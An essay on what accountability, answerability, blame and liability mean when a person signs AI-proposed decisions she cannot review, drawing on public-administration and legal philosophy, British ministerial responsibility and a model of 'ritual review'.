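# Accountability and blame when the person who signs could not review the decision

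## What accountability, answerability, liability and blame mean

Many organisations let software propose a decision, then require a person to approve it with a signature or a click before it takes effect, and record who approved it. People who defend such sign-offs usually say that a human being ought to be accountable for the outcome. In the study of public administration, accountability means a relation in which someone must explain and justify what they did to a body that can question and judge them. Blame is different, because a person can take the blame for a bad decision without ever getting the chance to explain. The difference matters most when the signer (the person whose recorded approval the decision needs) could not review the decision, meaning that they could not examine it well enough to have rejected it for a reason of their own.

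In a hypothetical benefits office, one AI system reads each claim and proposes to grant or refuse it, and a second AI system scores the proposal. An officer then signs the decision. She signs 400 in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. Reading one file properly takes 12 minutes, so she could properly read only 40 a day. One of the refusals she signs is wrong, because the claimant met every condition. The agency discovers the mistake and disciplines the officer.

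People use "accountability" for at least four things: accountability proper, answerability, blameworthiness and liability. Her managers will probably say she was accountable for the refusal and point to her signature, but the disciplinary action is evidence of only one of the four.

### Accountability as a relation to a forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Now citizens expect accounts from the authorities. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and his definition stays close to it. He defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum,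 the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The wrong refusal could therefore create two separate relations, one in which the officer explains herself to her manager and another in which the agency explains itself to parliament. The forum can also be a person or a body. Bovens lists superiors, ministers, journalists, parliaments, courts and audit offices. The forum need not employ the actor or have delegated any power to the actor. A court that hears the claimant's case is a forum even though it delegated nothing to the officer.

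The actor must have an obligation to come forward. The obligation can be formal, like a duty to testify, or informal, like the expectation that an official will face the press. An organisation may also impose it on itself by commissioning an audit. A relation does not count as accountability if the actor is free to say whatever she likes to nobody in particular. Bare facts are also not enough, at least after a failure. If the officer reports only that she signed the refusal at 2.15 in the afternoon, the forum will still want to know why she signed it.

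The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can approve or condemn the conduct. Bovens deliberately writes "consequences" where other scholars write "sanctions". A definition that required sanctions would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. It would also suggest that forums exist to find fault, although they often approve of what an actor did and sometimes reward it. Consequences in his sense include fines, dismissal, bad publicity and the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. Another body may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

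Two related practices, transparency and participation, fall outside Bovens's definition of accountability. Publishing a daily log of every refusal with the signing officer's initials would be transparency. The log may give a forum what it needs, but publication alone does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Consulting claimants' groups before the agency installs the two AI systems would be participation, which contributes to a decision before it is made, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct.

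We can also use the definition to test the disciplinary action. If a manager saw the wrong refusal in the log and sent the officer a written warning the same afternoon, there was an actor and a consequence, but nobody required her to explain or asked her questions. By Bovens's criteria, the agency punished her without holding her to account. If a panel had first heard her describe the 72 seconds, and could have decided either way based on what she said, the same warning would have resulted from an accountability relation.

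### Whether accountability needs a penalty

Not everyone would accept that test. The public-management scholar Robert Behn wrote that "accountability means punishment", which *Public Accountability* (Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, 2014) calls only slightly exaggerated. Some scholars, by contrast, think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, even if the forum has no power to act afterwards.

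In his chapter of *The Self-Restraining State* (1999), the political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability into answerability, the duty of public officials to inform others about what they are doing and to explain it, and enforcement, the capacity of accounting agencies to impose sanctions on power-holders who violate their public duties. Bovens and colleagues quote a definition that Auel built on this work, in which A is accountable to B when A must inform B about past or future actions, justify them, and suffer punishment for misconduct. This is wider than Bovens's definition because it includes future actions, so an official could satisfy part of it by explaining a plan, but narrower because it specifies punishment.

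Bovens sides with those who require that the actor face possible consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not impose any. His wording seems better for designing a sign-off, since a refused claimant can often reach a body that can correct the decision long before reaching one that can punish somebody. Schedler's division is more useful for diagnosis, because it separates two defects that need different repairs. The same-day written warning is enforcement with no answerability. If the officer instead gave a full and frank account to an inquiry with no powers and no audience, that would be answerability with no enforcement.

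### A virtue or a mechanism

In *'Accountability'*, Richard Mulgan (2000) writes that the core sense of accountability is being called to account by someone for one's actions. Writers had already extended the word to four other things: what guides officials from within, such as a sense of duty; institutions that control officials by means other than calling them to account; ways of making officials responsive to what the public wants; and dialogue among citizens in which nobody has to account for anything. Mulgan grants that each extension is intelligible because it is related to the core practice, but he objects that these extensions weaken the importance of external scrutiny.

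The benefits agency could call the officer accountable in all four senses, because she is conscientious, because the software locks her out of cases above a certain value, because the agency surveys claimants every year, or because it holds public meetings about its use of AI. All of these might be worth having, but she could still work there for a decade without anyone outside her office asking her to explain a refusal.

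Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, sorts much of this confusion into two uses of the word. Some people treat accountability as a virtue of officials and organisations, close to responsiveness and a willingness to act fairly and openly. Others treat it as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account afterwards. The first use is common in American debate, the second in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. Between 2001 and 2006 the word appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress, usually as praise. One of the resulting laws, the Syria Accountability Act, was meant to end Syrian support for terrorism and Syria's presence in Lebanon. Bovens and colleagues point out that it was not meant to create any procedure for rendering an account.

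People disagree about what accountability as a virtue requires. Bovens recalls a dispute that began in the 1930s between Herman Finer, who held that a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, and Carl Friedrich, who wanted responsiveness to "commonly felt needs and wants". The officer who keeps up her 400 signatures a day may be the accountable one by Finer's standard, if the government has set that pace, while a colleague who reads the files and lets the queue grow may be the accountable one by Friedrich's.

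Whether a mechanism exists is easier to establish than whether an officer is scrupulous, because one can check for a forum, a duty to explain, questions and possible consequences. Either can exist without the other. A scrupulous officer may keep careful notes that no forum ever requests, and a careless one may work under a tribunal that examines every refusal. Since the practical problem is how to judge or design a sign-off, "accountability" from here on means the mechanism.

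### Answerability in moral philosophy

Schedler's answerability is a duty that institutions impose on officials, but moral philosophers use the word for something that does not require an institution. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Angela Smith (2012) argues that a person is morally responsible for something when it would make sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it. This excludes her height and her heartbeat, but includes her actions, most of her attitudes and many of the things she fails to notice, because these reflect her assessment of what there is reason to do.

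Two of Smith's qualifications matter for signers. First, the words "in principle" mean that a person can be answerable even when there is no forum and nobody is in a position to make the demand, as long as the demand would make sense. Second, answerability opens a person to criticism only if what she did violates some moral norm. A judge who decides a case correctly, for example, is fully answerable for the ruling and can justify it.

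Not every reply is an answer. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering as giving reasons that at least purport to justify the action or attitude. Suppose the claimant asks the officer why she signed, and the officer replies that the file was number 212 that day and the system had marked it as safe. That may accurately describe what happened, but it becomes an answer only when she offers it as a reason why signing was the right thing to do.

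David Shoemaker, whose 2011 article prompted Smith's, thinks answerability is only one of three kinds of moral responsibility. The others are attributability, where something reflects on who a person is even though she could give no reasons for it, and accountability, which he thinks has more demanding preconditions. One of his examples is a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, while judging him worthless. Shoemaker argues that asking her to justify her care would be pointless, yet the care reflects on who she is. Smith doubts the example, since the mother would probably give their shared history as her reason, but she concedes that she sees no way to settle the disagreement. She thinks that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to another person. The disagreement matters little for the officer, because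 both accept answerability as a real kind of responsibility. But a philosopher who writes "accountability" may not have a forum in mind.

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff also understands responsibility as answerability, but in *Answering for Crime* (2007) he holds that a person is answerable to those who have the standing to call her to account. He developed the point in a 2009 article with the case of a doctor, who must answer for a patient's treatment to the patient and to her colleagues. If a non-medical acquaintance challenges her about the treatment, she may reply that it is none of his business, and her colleagues have no claim to an account of her religious beliefs. An account of someone's responsibility therefore has to specify what she answers for, to whom, and in what role. The benefits officer answers in her role as signer, so what she must answer for depends on what that role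 includes.

Answerability is also easier to incur on Duff's account than on Smith's. He imagines that Brian burns Hilda's copy of *Time* on a bonfire, believing with good reason that it is his own. Brian has done nothing blameworthy, but Hilda may still expect him to explain how it happened and to apologise, and she would be right to resent it if he expressed only the regret of a bystander. On this view, answerability requires some minimal control over the event, but not knowledge of what one was doing. The two accounts can therefore differ about the officer. Because a refusal she never read does not reflect any assessment she made of the claimant, Smith's test would apply most naturally to her decision to sign unread files. Duff's reasoning about Brian suggests that she may owe the claimant an answer for the refusal itself.

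### From answering to blame and penalty

Holding someone answerable starts an exchange that may end in blame. A person is blameworthy when she did wrong and has neither a justification nor an excuse. Duff says the typical defence takes the form "Yes, I did, but …". The person accepts responsibility with the "yes", and after the "but" argues that she is not to blame.

In *The Mark of Responsibility*, John Gardner distinguishes two ways a person can explain her action, justification and excuse. A justification is a direct rational explanation. She claims that the reasons for her action were not all defeated by reasons against it, and that she acted on some of the undefeated ones. An excuse is an indirect explanation. She concedes that she did not act for adequate reasons, but explains how she came to act as she did in a way that makes it unfair to condemn her.

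The officer might offer a justification: she signed the batch unread because holding it back would have left hundreds of people without money for the weekend, and a few errors, which the agency could reverse on Monday, were the lesser harm. Or she might offer an excuse: she ought to have refused to sign, but her manager had threatened to dismiss anyone who fell below 400, and most reasonable people in her place would have given in. Either clears her of blame if the facts support it. If the justification holds, she should do the same next Friday, but if only the excuse holds, the signing was wrong, and the agency's process produces wrongs for which it would be unfair to blame the person who signs.

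Some replies are neither. If the officer can show that a software fault applied her signature while she was at lunch, she is denying that she did anything, not answering "yes, but". In Duff's example, a gang throws a man at a window and the window breaks, but the man did not break it. Lawyers also often use "excuse" more narrowly than moral philosophers do. Where an offence requires intention or recklessness, an honest mistake means that the accused never committed it, so there is nothing to excuse. A signer who tells a tribunal that she has an excuse should know which usage the tribunal follows.

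Liability is exposure to a penalty or to a duty to compensate. *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility* (Duff, 2024) distinguishes it from responsibility in criminal law. A person is responsible if a court can call her to answer for an offence, and liable if the court can convict her, which it can do once she fails to offer a defence that clears her. English law on drug possession once imposed strict liability, so the prosecution did not have to show that the accused knew or suspected that the thing in his possession was a controlled drug. The present law still convicts a person who offers no defence, but he is acquitted if he proves that he neither believed nor suspected that it was a controlled drug and had no reason to suspect it. Duff calls this strict responsibility, because the accused must answer before anyone has shown that he was at fault. For an ordinary offence such as criminal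 damage, the prosecution must first prove intention or recklessness.

An agency's disciplinary code could follow any of these patterns. It could penalise the signer for every wrong refusal, penalise her unless she shows that she took due care, or penalise her only if the agency proves that she was careless. How much the second rule protects the signer depends on whether "due care" means reading the file for 12 minutes or doing what a careful person can do in 72 seconds.

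### The four apart

Each of the four can occur without the other three. The variations below change the officer's circumstances and keep the wrong refusal.

| Present alone | What happens | Why the other three are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The officer clicks "hold", and a software fault records an approval. An appeals panel obliges her to account for it, questions her, gives its judgement and reverses the refusal. It has no power to penalise staff. | The approval was not her act, so she has no reasons to give for it and did no wrong. She faces no penalty. |
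| Answerability | She takes the full 12 minutes and refuses the claim because an employer's record shows income that the claimant never had. The claimant asks her why. | Her mistake was reasonable, which excuses her. No rule obliges her to reply, and nothing can follow from her reply. |
| Blameworthiness | She reads the file, sees that the claim is good, and signs the refusal out of spite. The claimant dies without relatives, and the agency closes and destroys its records. | No forum and no penalty remain, and nobody is left with the standing to ask for her reasons. |
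| Liability | While she is on leave, the system prints her name on the refusal. A pay rule fines the named officer for each wrong refusal, without a hearing. | She did nothing, so she has nothing to answer for and no blame to bear. Nobody hears her. |

Smith would say that the officer who made the spiteful refusal is still answerable, because it would make sense to demand her reasons even if nobody were there to do so. She is blameworthy without being answerable only if, as Duff thinks, answering requires someone entitled to ask. Duff would also call the fine for the officer on leave unjust, because he holds that a person can justly be liable only for what she is responsible for. The fine would still come out of her pay, and a signer needs a word for that exposure whether or not it is just.

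In the original case, the disciplinary action shows that the officer was liable. Whether she was accountable depends on whether anyone with power over the outcome heard her first. Whether she was blameworthy depends on what one can fairly expect of a person with 72 seconds per file. The uncertainty about blame leads to two later disputes. One is over whether machine decisions leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone should be responsible although no one meets the usual conditions. The other is over the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's name for a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Both disputes depend on which of accountability, answerability, liability and blame a signature creates when the signer could not review the decision. The agency's managers skipped that question when they pointed to the signature.

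## Checking whether anyone can demand an account of the signature

The benefits agency's managers pointed to a signature, but a signature shows only who approved the refusal. Bovens's definition can serve as a checklist for checking whether anyone can make the officer account for the refusal. Checking one kind of decision at a time is best, because the same officer may have to explain a refusal to a tribunal but not have to explain a three-week delay to anyone.

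### What to establish about a forum

The first step is to name the forum, meaning the body that can demand the account. "The public" is too vague because it makes nobody in particular responsible for asking. Bovens lists five kinds of forum that public officials face: political ones such as parliaments, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional disciplinary bodies, and social ones such as clients' associations. He calls this the problem of many eyes, since each kind wants different information and applies different standards. An auditor might praise the officer for clearing 400 files a day, while a court might find the refusals in those files unlawful.

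The signer's reason for giving an account also matters. A manager or a court has formal power over her. An ombudsman usually has little formal power but reports to a minister or a parliament that has more, which Bovens calls diagonal accountability. A clients' association generally has no formal power and doesn't report to a body that does, so the agency answers it only if it feels it should.

The next thing to check is what the forum may ask. If it may ask only whether the refusal was correct, it will never hear that the officer had 72 seconds. Bovens's 2005 handbook chapter cites a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock of research on how people make decisions they expect to have to justify. People thought most self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. They also had to know that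 the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about both accuracy and how they had decided. Their decisions tended to get worse when the audience cared only about results. An officer with 72 seconds has little time to think harder for any audience, but the finding still counts against a manager who looks only at the number of signatures and the number of errors.

The next step is to establish what the signer must disclose. If she could not review the file, the useful facts are how long she had, what the screen showed, whether she opened the file and who decided how fast she had to work. She can disclose these only if somebody recorded them and she is free to talk. An agency limits her account in advance if it keeps no copy of the screen, or if its contract with the software supplier forbids staff to describe the scoring.

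Somebody must also judge the account, and that need not be the person who asked the questions. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, suggest checking whether the forum has enough power to investigate, enough capacity to process what it finds, and a reason to ask relevant questions. Capacity is a particular concern with machine decisions. If the members of a tribunal cannot tell what the second AI system's score means, they are no better able to review the decision than the officer was, and they may base their judgment on the one fact they do understand, that she signed.

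The final step is to list the possible consequences for the signer separately from those for the decision. A warning to the officer doesn't get the claimant her money, and a reversal that does may change nothing in the office.

### The officer before three forums

Suppose the agency sends refused claimants a standard letter, the manager chose the figure of 400 a day, and a tribunal can call witnesses, replace the decision and order the agency to produce records. Tribunals may differ in these powers, so anyone designing a real sign-off would have to look them up.

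| | Claimant | Manager | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forum may ask | Anything, but she does not know about the 72 seconds | Anything about the officer's work | Whether the claimant met the conditions, and how the agency decided |
| What the officer must disclose | Nothing | Whatever her employment requires | Nothing, unless the tribunal calls her |
| Who judges | Nobody with any power | The manager | The tribunal's members |
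| What can follow | Nothing, unless she takes the matter further | A warning, dismissal or a slower pace | A new decision on the claim |

Although the claimant has the best reason to ask for an account of the signature, she has the least power to get one. Duff might say that the officer owes her an answer, but that moral claim does not make her a forum in Bovens's sense. Bovens has similar doubts about public panels and interest groups because they often cannot judge or sanction anyone. She is better placed if she can complain to an ombudsman or tribunal that must consider her case, since someone other than the questioner may impose the consequences. The refusal letter should therefore name that body and explain how the agency reached the decision, including how long the officer had to review it.

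On paper, the manager meets every requirement for a forum. But if the manager asks the signer, "Why did you not see that this was a good claim?", the honest answer is "Because you gave me 72 seconds", and the manager then has to judge their own order. This forum therefore works only as well as the one above it, where the manager must explain the figure of 400. Bovens considers such internal accounts indispensable to external ones, but does not strictly count them as public accountability because outsiders usually cannot see them.

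The tribunal is the claimant's strongest forum, but the officer may not have to answer to it at all. The agency sends a lawyer and papers, the tribunal replaces the refusal, and the officer may never hear of it. In that case only the agency was accountable. The officer becomes accountable to the tribunal only if it calls her and asks how she came to sign. It might then learn what the agency's lawyer would not volunteer, that she had just as little time for each of the other 399 decisions she signed that day.

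### Punishment without questions, and questions without consequences

Punishment without a demand for an explanation usually shows in the paperwork. The penalty is dated before any request for an explanation, or everyone with the same number of errors gets the same letter, or the form has no space for a reply. If there was a hearing, one can ask whether anything the signer could have said would have changed the outcome.

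A hearing may be of little use if the forum chooses its standard after the event. Bovens says political forums sometimes do this, and gives the example of Derek Lewis, the head of the British Prison Service, who lost his job over a politically sensitive escape by IRA prisoners even though he had achieved almost all the tasks in his contract. A signer is in much the same position if her agency rewards her for 400 signatures a day, then judges her by a different standard when one of them turns out to be wrong.

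In the opposite failure, people give full accounts and nothing happens. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but said it had not aimed to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that naming culprits would have broken up the commission. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues that this was a practical problem even for people who do not want to punish anyone. The report named impersonal causes such as a "failure of imagination", so readers could not tell which officials had made which decisions, what alternatives they had, or which posts needed redesigning. Many of the recommendations were dropped or weakened.

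A reviewer can detect this failure in an agency by checking whether a forum's last ten findings changed anything, such as by leading to a reversed decision, a payment or a slower pace. Informal consequences count too. The former European commissioner Edith Cresson had to appear in court after allegations of nepotism, and Bovens treats the damage the publicity did to her career as a consequence in its own right.

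In 2005, Bovens required only that the actor feel obliged to explain himself. The actor's audience might be God or his own conscience, and sanctions were optional. Two years later, Bovens sided with Mulgan and the political scientist Kaare Strøm, who held that sanctions must at least be possible.

The dispute over sanctions is partly about what accountability is for. According to Bovens and colleagues, a forum meant to prevent abuse of power needs credible sanctions, whereas one meant to help officials learn should be strong enough to be taken seriously but safe enough that officials do not become defensive. They studied eight boards that oversee Dutch public agencies. The boards met about once every two months, mostly gave advice, preferred informal methods to their formal powers and generally supported what the managers proposed. Managers still felt accountable to the boards, largely because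 the boards had links to the minister. The people interviewed had some reason to describe the relationship as healthy. Even so, the study suggests that a forum can usually do without penalties if the actor knows that consequences are possible.

### When many people contributed

Several people besides the officer contributed to the wrong refusal. A supplier built the scoring system, somebody at the agency bought it, and a manager set the pace. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a decision to which many contributed in many ways. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether she had acted voluntarily.

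*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) applies these two criteria to excuses that a signer might well use. One is that somebody else would have signed if she had not. If that excuses her, it also excuses each of her colleagues, and then nobody is responsible. Another is that she had no choice, which usually means that she did not choose her options. The officer could have signed without reading, refused to sign, or let the queue grow, and an inquiry should establish which of these were realistic. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A superior can be responsible for an error he did not foresee if he should have known that errors of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to hurry. This argument counts more against the manager who chose 400 than against the officer.

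The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The wrong refusal looks like fragmented responsibility, since the supplier might answer for the faulty proposal, the manager for the pace and the officer for signing a file she had not read. If investigators ask only who refused the claim, they are likely to hold only the signer responsible.

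A forum still has to decide whom to call, and Bovens describes four ways of choosing. One is to call the organisation itself, which courts and auditors often do because it saves them from working out which official did what. This spares the officer from being singled out and gives the claimant an opponent that can pay. However, Bovens points out that a penalty on the organisation may come too late, fall on innocent staff or be paid from public funds. Thompson adds that individual members suffer many of the consequences anyway. The officer, for example, could face a disciplinary hearing months later where the tribunal's finding against the agency forms the case against her.

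A forum can also call the person at the top, who answers to outsiders for everyone below. Inside the organization, each superior questions the next level down. This shields the officer from parliament and the press but not from her manager. Everyone in the middle is both actor and forum, so a director who faces a hard question can put it to the manager, who can put it to the officer. Only two AI systems are below the officer, so the questioning stops with her unless the agency has given her a way to get reasons from them or from the supplier.

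The forum can also hold any member answerable for everything the organisation did, simply because she belongs to it. Bovens thinks this suits only special cases, such as cabinets and other small collegiate bodies. He argues that in the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would be unjust to treat the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them and a statistician who only processed data as if they had done the same thing. A signer is more exposed to this method than most of her colleagues, because a forum that can pick anyone will probably pick the person whose name is on the document.

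Lastly, the forum can call each person to answer for her own part. Bovens considers this morally the most adequate method, and disciplinary tribunals use it for doctors. The officer would then answer for signing files she had not read, but not for the supplier's error. Bovens warns that the method assumes officials have enough freedom to make up their own minds, which hierarchy and group pressure can take away. Evidence is another problem, because the officer's contribution is recorded with a name and a time, while the decision to set the pace at 400 may survive only in somebody's memory of a meeting. Individual accountability is fair to her only if the forum investigates the undocumented contributions as thoroughly as the signature.

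### Ministers who answer for their departments

Long before benefits offices were automated, people had to answer for decisions they did not make. Under Britain's convention of individual ministerial responsibility, civil servants answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do. Joshua Chambers, writing for *Civil Service World*, quotes a House of Commons Library paper that traces the convention to the nineteenth century, when government did so little that one could assume a competent minister had personal control of a department. The convention therefore began when ministers could review what they answered for, and it has continued even though they no longer can. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* (2012) quotes Margaret Hodge, then chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, who said that the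 Home Office had 28 civil servants when Lord Haldane established the convention and 34,000 when she spoke. She thought it was a mistake to believe one minister could be accountable for them all.

The best-known statements of the convention come from the Crichel Down affair. The Air Ministry bought Crichel Down, 725 acres of downland in Dorset, before the Second World War as a bombing range. The Ministry of Agriculture took it over in 1950, and the independent Agricultural Land Commission decided that it should become a single farm. In 1952 Commander Marten asked for the return of land that had belonged to his wife's family. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, asked the Commission to reconsider, and it gave the same advice.

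Dugdale's speech of 20 July 1954 (Hansard, 1954) shows how little of the reasoning reached him. The Commission sent him its conclusion without the supporting material, as was its normal practice, and he had wrong information about how the Air Ministry had acquired the land. He did send a junior minister, Lord Carrington, to inspect the land, then weighed the family's claim against the national food shortage and approved the single farm. The officials who arranged a sale to the Commissioners of Crown Lands, the trustees of the Crown's estates, learned too late that earlier applicants for the land had been promised consideration.

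A public inquiry under Sir Andrew Clark found no corruption but criticised five civil servants. Dugdale told the Commons that he must accept full responsibility for his officials' mistakes, just as he took the credit for their successes. He ended his speech by announcing his resignation.

Bovens's definition fits the debate well, because Dugdale explained his decisions at length to a forum that could question and condemn him, and he lost his office. But his case is a poor example of a minister losing office over other people's decisions, because he had made the main decision himself. The Constitution Committee notes that he also appeared to have lost the confidence of his backbenchers, who disliked the ministry's policy. David Allen Green, writing in *Prospect*, argues more cynically that papers from the period suggest it suited Dugdale to claim he was selflessly taking the blame.

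The officials' situation is closer to a signer's. They had helped the inquiry establish the facts without facing any charge, and its report then censured them in public. Dugdale asked for their explanations only afterwards. A small committee read these, interviewed the five officials and recommended moving one to other duties. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, defended asking for the explanations by arguing that a person who may face punishment should know the complaint and have a chance to answer it. An agency that disciplines signers could adopt the same rule, but would do better to apply it before censuring them.

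In the same speech, recorded in Hansard, Maxwell Fyfe set out four categories that govern when a minister must defend an official:

- The official carried out the minister's explicit order. The minister must protect her.
- The official acted properly under the minister's policy. The minister must protect and defend her.
- The official made a mistake or caused a delay in a matter that neither raised an important policy question nor seriously affected anyone's individual rights. The minister accepts responsibility, promises to put things right and does not expose her to public criticism.
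- The official's conduct was reprehensible, and the minister disapproves of it and did not know of it beforehand. The minister need not defend her, but must still tell Parliament what went wrong.

The benefits officer fits none of these well. If her superiors ordered 400 signatures a day, the protection for explicit orders seems to cover her speed, but nobody ordered her to refuse a good claim. The protection for ordinary mistakes does not apply, because a wrong refusal seriously involves someone's individual rights, yet it is hard to call her reprehensible for keeping to the pace. Maxwell Fyfe left no clear place for an honest mistake that deprives a citizen of an entitlement, and signing off benefit claims this fast will keep producing such mistakes.

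In 1954, critics were already saying that government had grown too large for a minister to keep track of. Maxwell Fyfe answered that a minister can issue standing instructions and make rules that bring important, difficult or politically dangerous matters to his attention. By that reasoning, a minister who knew nothing of a bad decision can still answer for the rules that failed to bring it to his attention.

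### Accountable but not responsible

In 1997 both Houses of Parliament resolved that ministers have a duty to account, and to be held to account, for what their departments and agencies do. The resolutions followed the dismissal of Derek Lewis and an inquiry into arms sales to Iraq. A Commons committee had recommended them in its report *Ministerial Accountability and Responsibility*. Some politicians distinguish sharply between those two words. Lord Howard, Home Secretary from 1993 to 1997, told the Constitution Committee that ministers are accountable to Parliament for everything within their department's remit but are not responsible for all of it. On this view, accountability means answering for a decision and its consequences, while responsibility is the praise or blame that belongs to whoever made it.

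This is coherent, since a person can owe an account without deserving blame. The objection is that it allows a minister to explain everything without facing any consequences. Thompson observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for others who were responsible. Howard's minister does not even have to make the gesture. If he answers Parliament's questions by saying that an official was at fault, he faces no consequences, and the official may be punished without being questioned by Parliament.

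The reply is that Parliament needs answers more than it needs someone to blame. Many witnesses told the Constitution Committee that Parliament gets the fullest answers when the current minister answers for everything the department does, including things the minister did not decide. On Maxwell Fyfe's account, a minister who escapes blame must still put the department right as part of the minister's responsibility to Parliament. Some ministers have accepted more responsibility than that. The Institute for Government cites Lord Carrington, who had earlier inspected Crichel Down and who resigned as Foreign Secretary in 1982 over his department's failure to foresee Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. It also says that political pressure tends to be a key factor in resignations and that the prime minister is the final judge of any breach of the ministerial code, so whether a minister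 keeps the job may depend little on how good an account he gave.

The Committee held that the two words have the same constitutional meaning. It feared that ministers who could avoid responsibility would do so when it suited them and still take the credit for whatever went well. The reply to this objection is convincing only if the minister's explanation leads to something other than blame, such as a corrected decision or a new rule.

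A benefits officer, like a minister, signs decisions that others worked out, but she lacks a minister's power to demand explanations from anyone in the department, change the standing instructions or discipline staff. She can tell a forum that 72 seconds is too short, but she cannot promise that next week's officers will have longer. The British convention therefore supports calling the head of the agency to answer for the refusal, and gives the agency no reason to treat a junior officer's signature as its own account.

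## Checking whether the signer could have judged the decision

Suppose the tribunal calls the benefits officer and she says she had 72 seconds. That explains the wrong refusal only if more time would have let her catch the mistake. If her screen showed only the first AI system's proposal and the second system's score, she could have looked at it for an hour without learning that the claimant met every condition. And if she had the whole file and an hour to read it, but didn't know how the rules treat part-time earnings, she might have signed the refusal anyway. People would say "she couldn't review it" in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

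### Too little time, no access, too little competence

An investigator can find out whether the signer lacked time, access or competence by testing her on old decisions whose correct outcome is already known. She first works through a few dozen on her usual screen with no time limit. If she now finds the errors, she had been short of time. If she doesn't, the investigator adds the claimant's documents, the rule that the software applied and the reasons for the score. Errors that she finds only then point to a lack of access. If she still misses errors that an experienced colleague finds in the same material, she lacks competence.

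Ordinary records also give some clues. When time is short, signers approve decisions faster than anyone could read them, and they miss more errors on busy days. When a signer lacks access, the log has no record of anyone opening the file, and she can only repeat what was on the screen when she has to give her reasons. Incompetence is harder to spot because the signer may open everything, take her time and feel sure of her answer. The best sign is probably that careful signers miss as many errors as hurried ones.

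Adding signers or reducing the number of decisions will fix a shortage of time, but neither helps if the officers' screen doesn't show enough to judge the decision. Access depends on whoever controls the material, which may be the software supplier. Training can supply competence if a person can learn the skill in a reasonable time. Otherwise the organisation needs a different signer, or has to ask this one to vouch for something she can judge. Fixing one problem can also expose another. Once the officer can open the file, a decision that took a five-second click takes 12 minutes of reading, and the agency may no longer have enough time for all its decisions.

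### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, model what happens when decisions arrive faster than people can review them. They focus on software development, where AI agents write changes to a program, automated checks test them, and a person approves each one before it goes live. But they think the analysis holds wherever machines produce decisions quickly and individuals must approve them one by one.

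The model starts from two properties that a person or body, E, can have in relation to a decision, D. E has *authority* if it holds the formal right to trigger D, if D has irreversible or externally binding effects, and if the organisation recognises E as the decision-maker. E can have authority without understanding anything about D. E has *capacity* if, in the time available, it can work out what went into D, how those inputs led to the result and how D might plausibly fail, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. Time, attention, working memory and access to the original material all limit capacity. A responsibility vacuum then exists under this condition:

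ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

There is a vacuum when a decision happened and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to judge it. The benefits officer had authority over the refusal but lacked the capacity to judge it. A trainee who happened to study the same file for an hour might have had that capacity, but the vacuum would remain unless the trainee could also have approved or stopped the refusal.

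Two rates determine when vacuums become common. G is the number of decisions needing approval that arrive in a given time, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision, so she has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to judge it. As G rises above H, she has less time for each decision and verification gets worse. Once G exceeds τH, where τ (tau) is a threshold that depends on the complexity of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and her tools, she no longer has enough time to understand a decision. Romanchuk and Bondar say that verification then stops working as a basis for deciding, and they compare the change to a phase transition. Review becomes "ritual review", in which the reviewer still approves or rejects, and an approval leaves the same record as before, but her action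 no longer depends on what she understands.

They assume that G can outgrow any fixed H, that a person must formally approve each decision, that nobody is responsible for decisions in batches, that authority attaches to single decisions, and that the organisation pressures people to go faster. Better tools and training may move the threshold, but as long as the assumptions hold, a large enough G will exceed it again. The organisation can then slow down, make somebody responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results.

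Their least obvious claim is that more automated checks make human review shallower. Each check adds a signal, such as a green tick, that the reviewer can take in much faster than the change itself. She has no more time than before, so she gives more of it to the ticks and less to the change. Colleagues come to expect this, and reading the original becomes unusual even though anyone could still do it. Since access is part of capacity, H falls. The claim concerns only how people use the results of the checks, which may be excellent at what they test.

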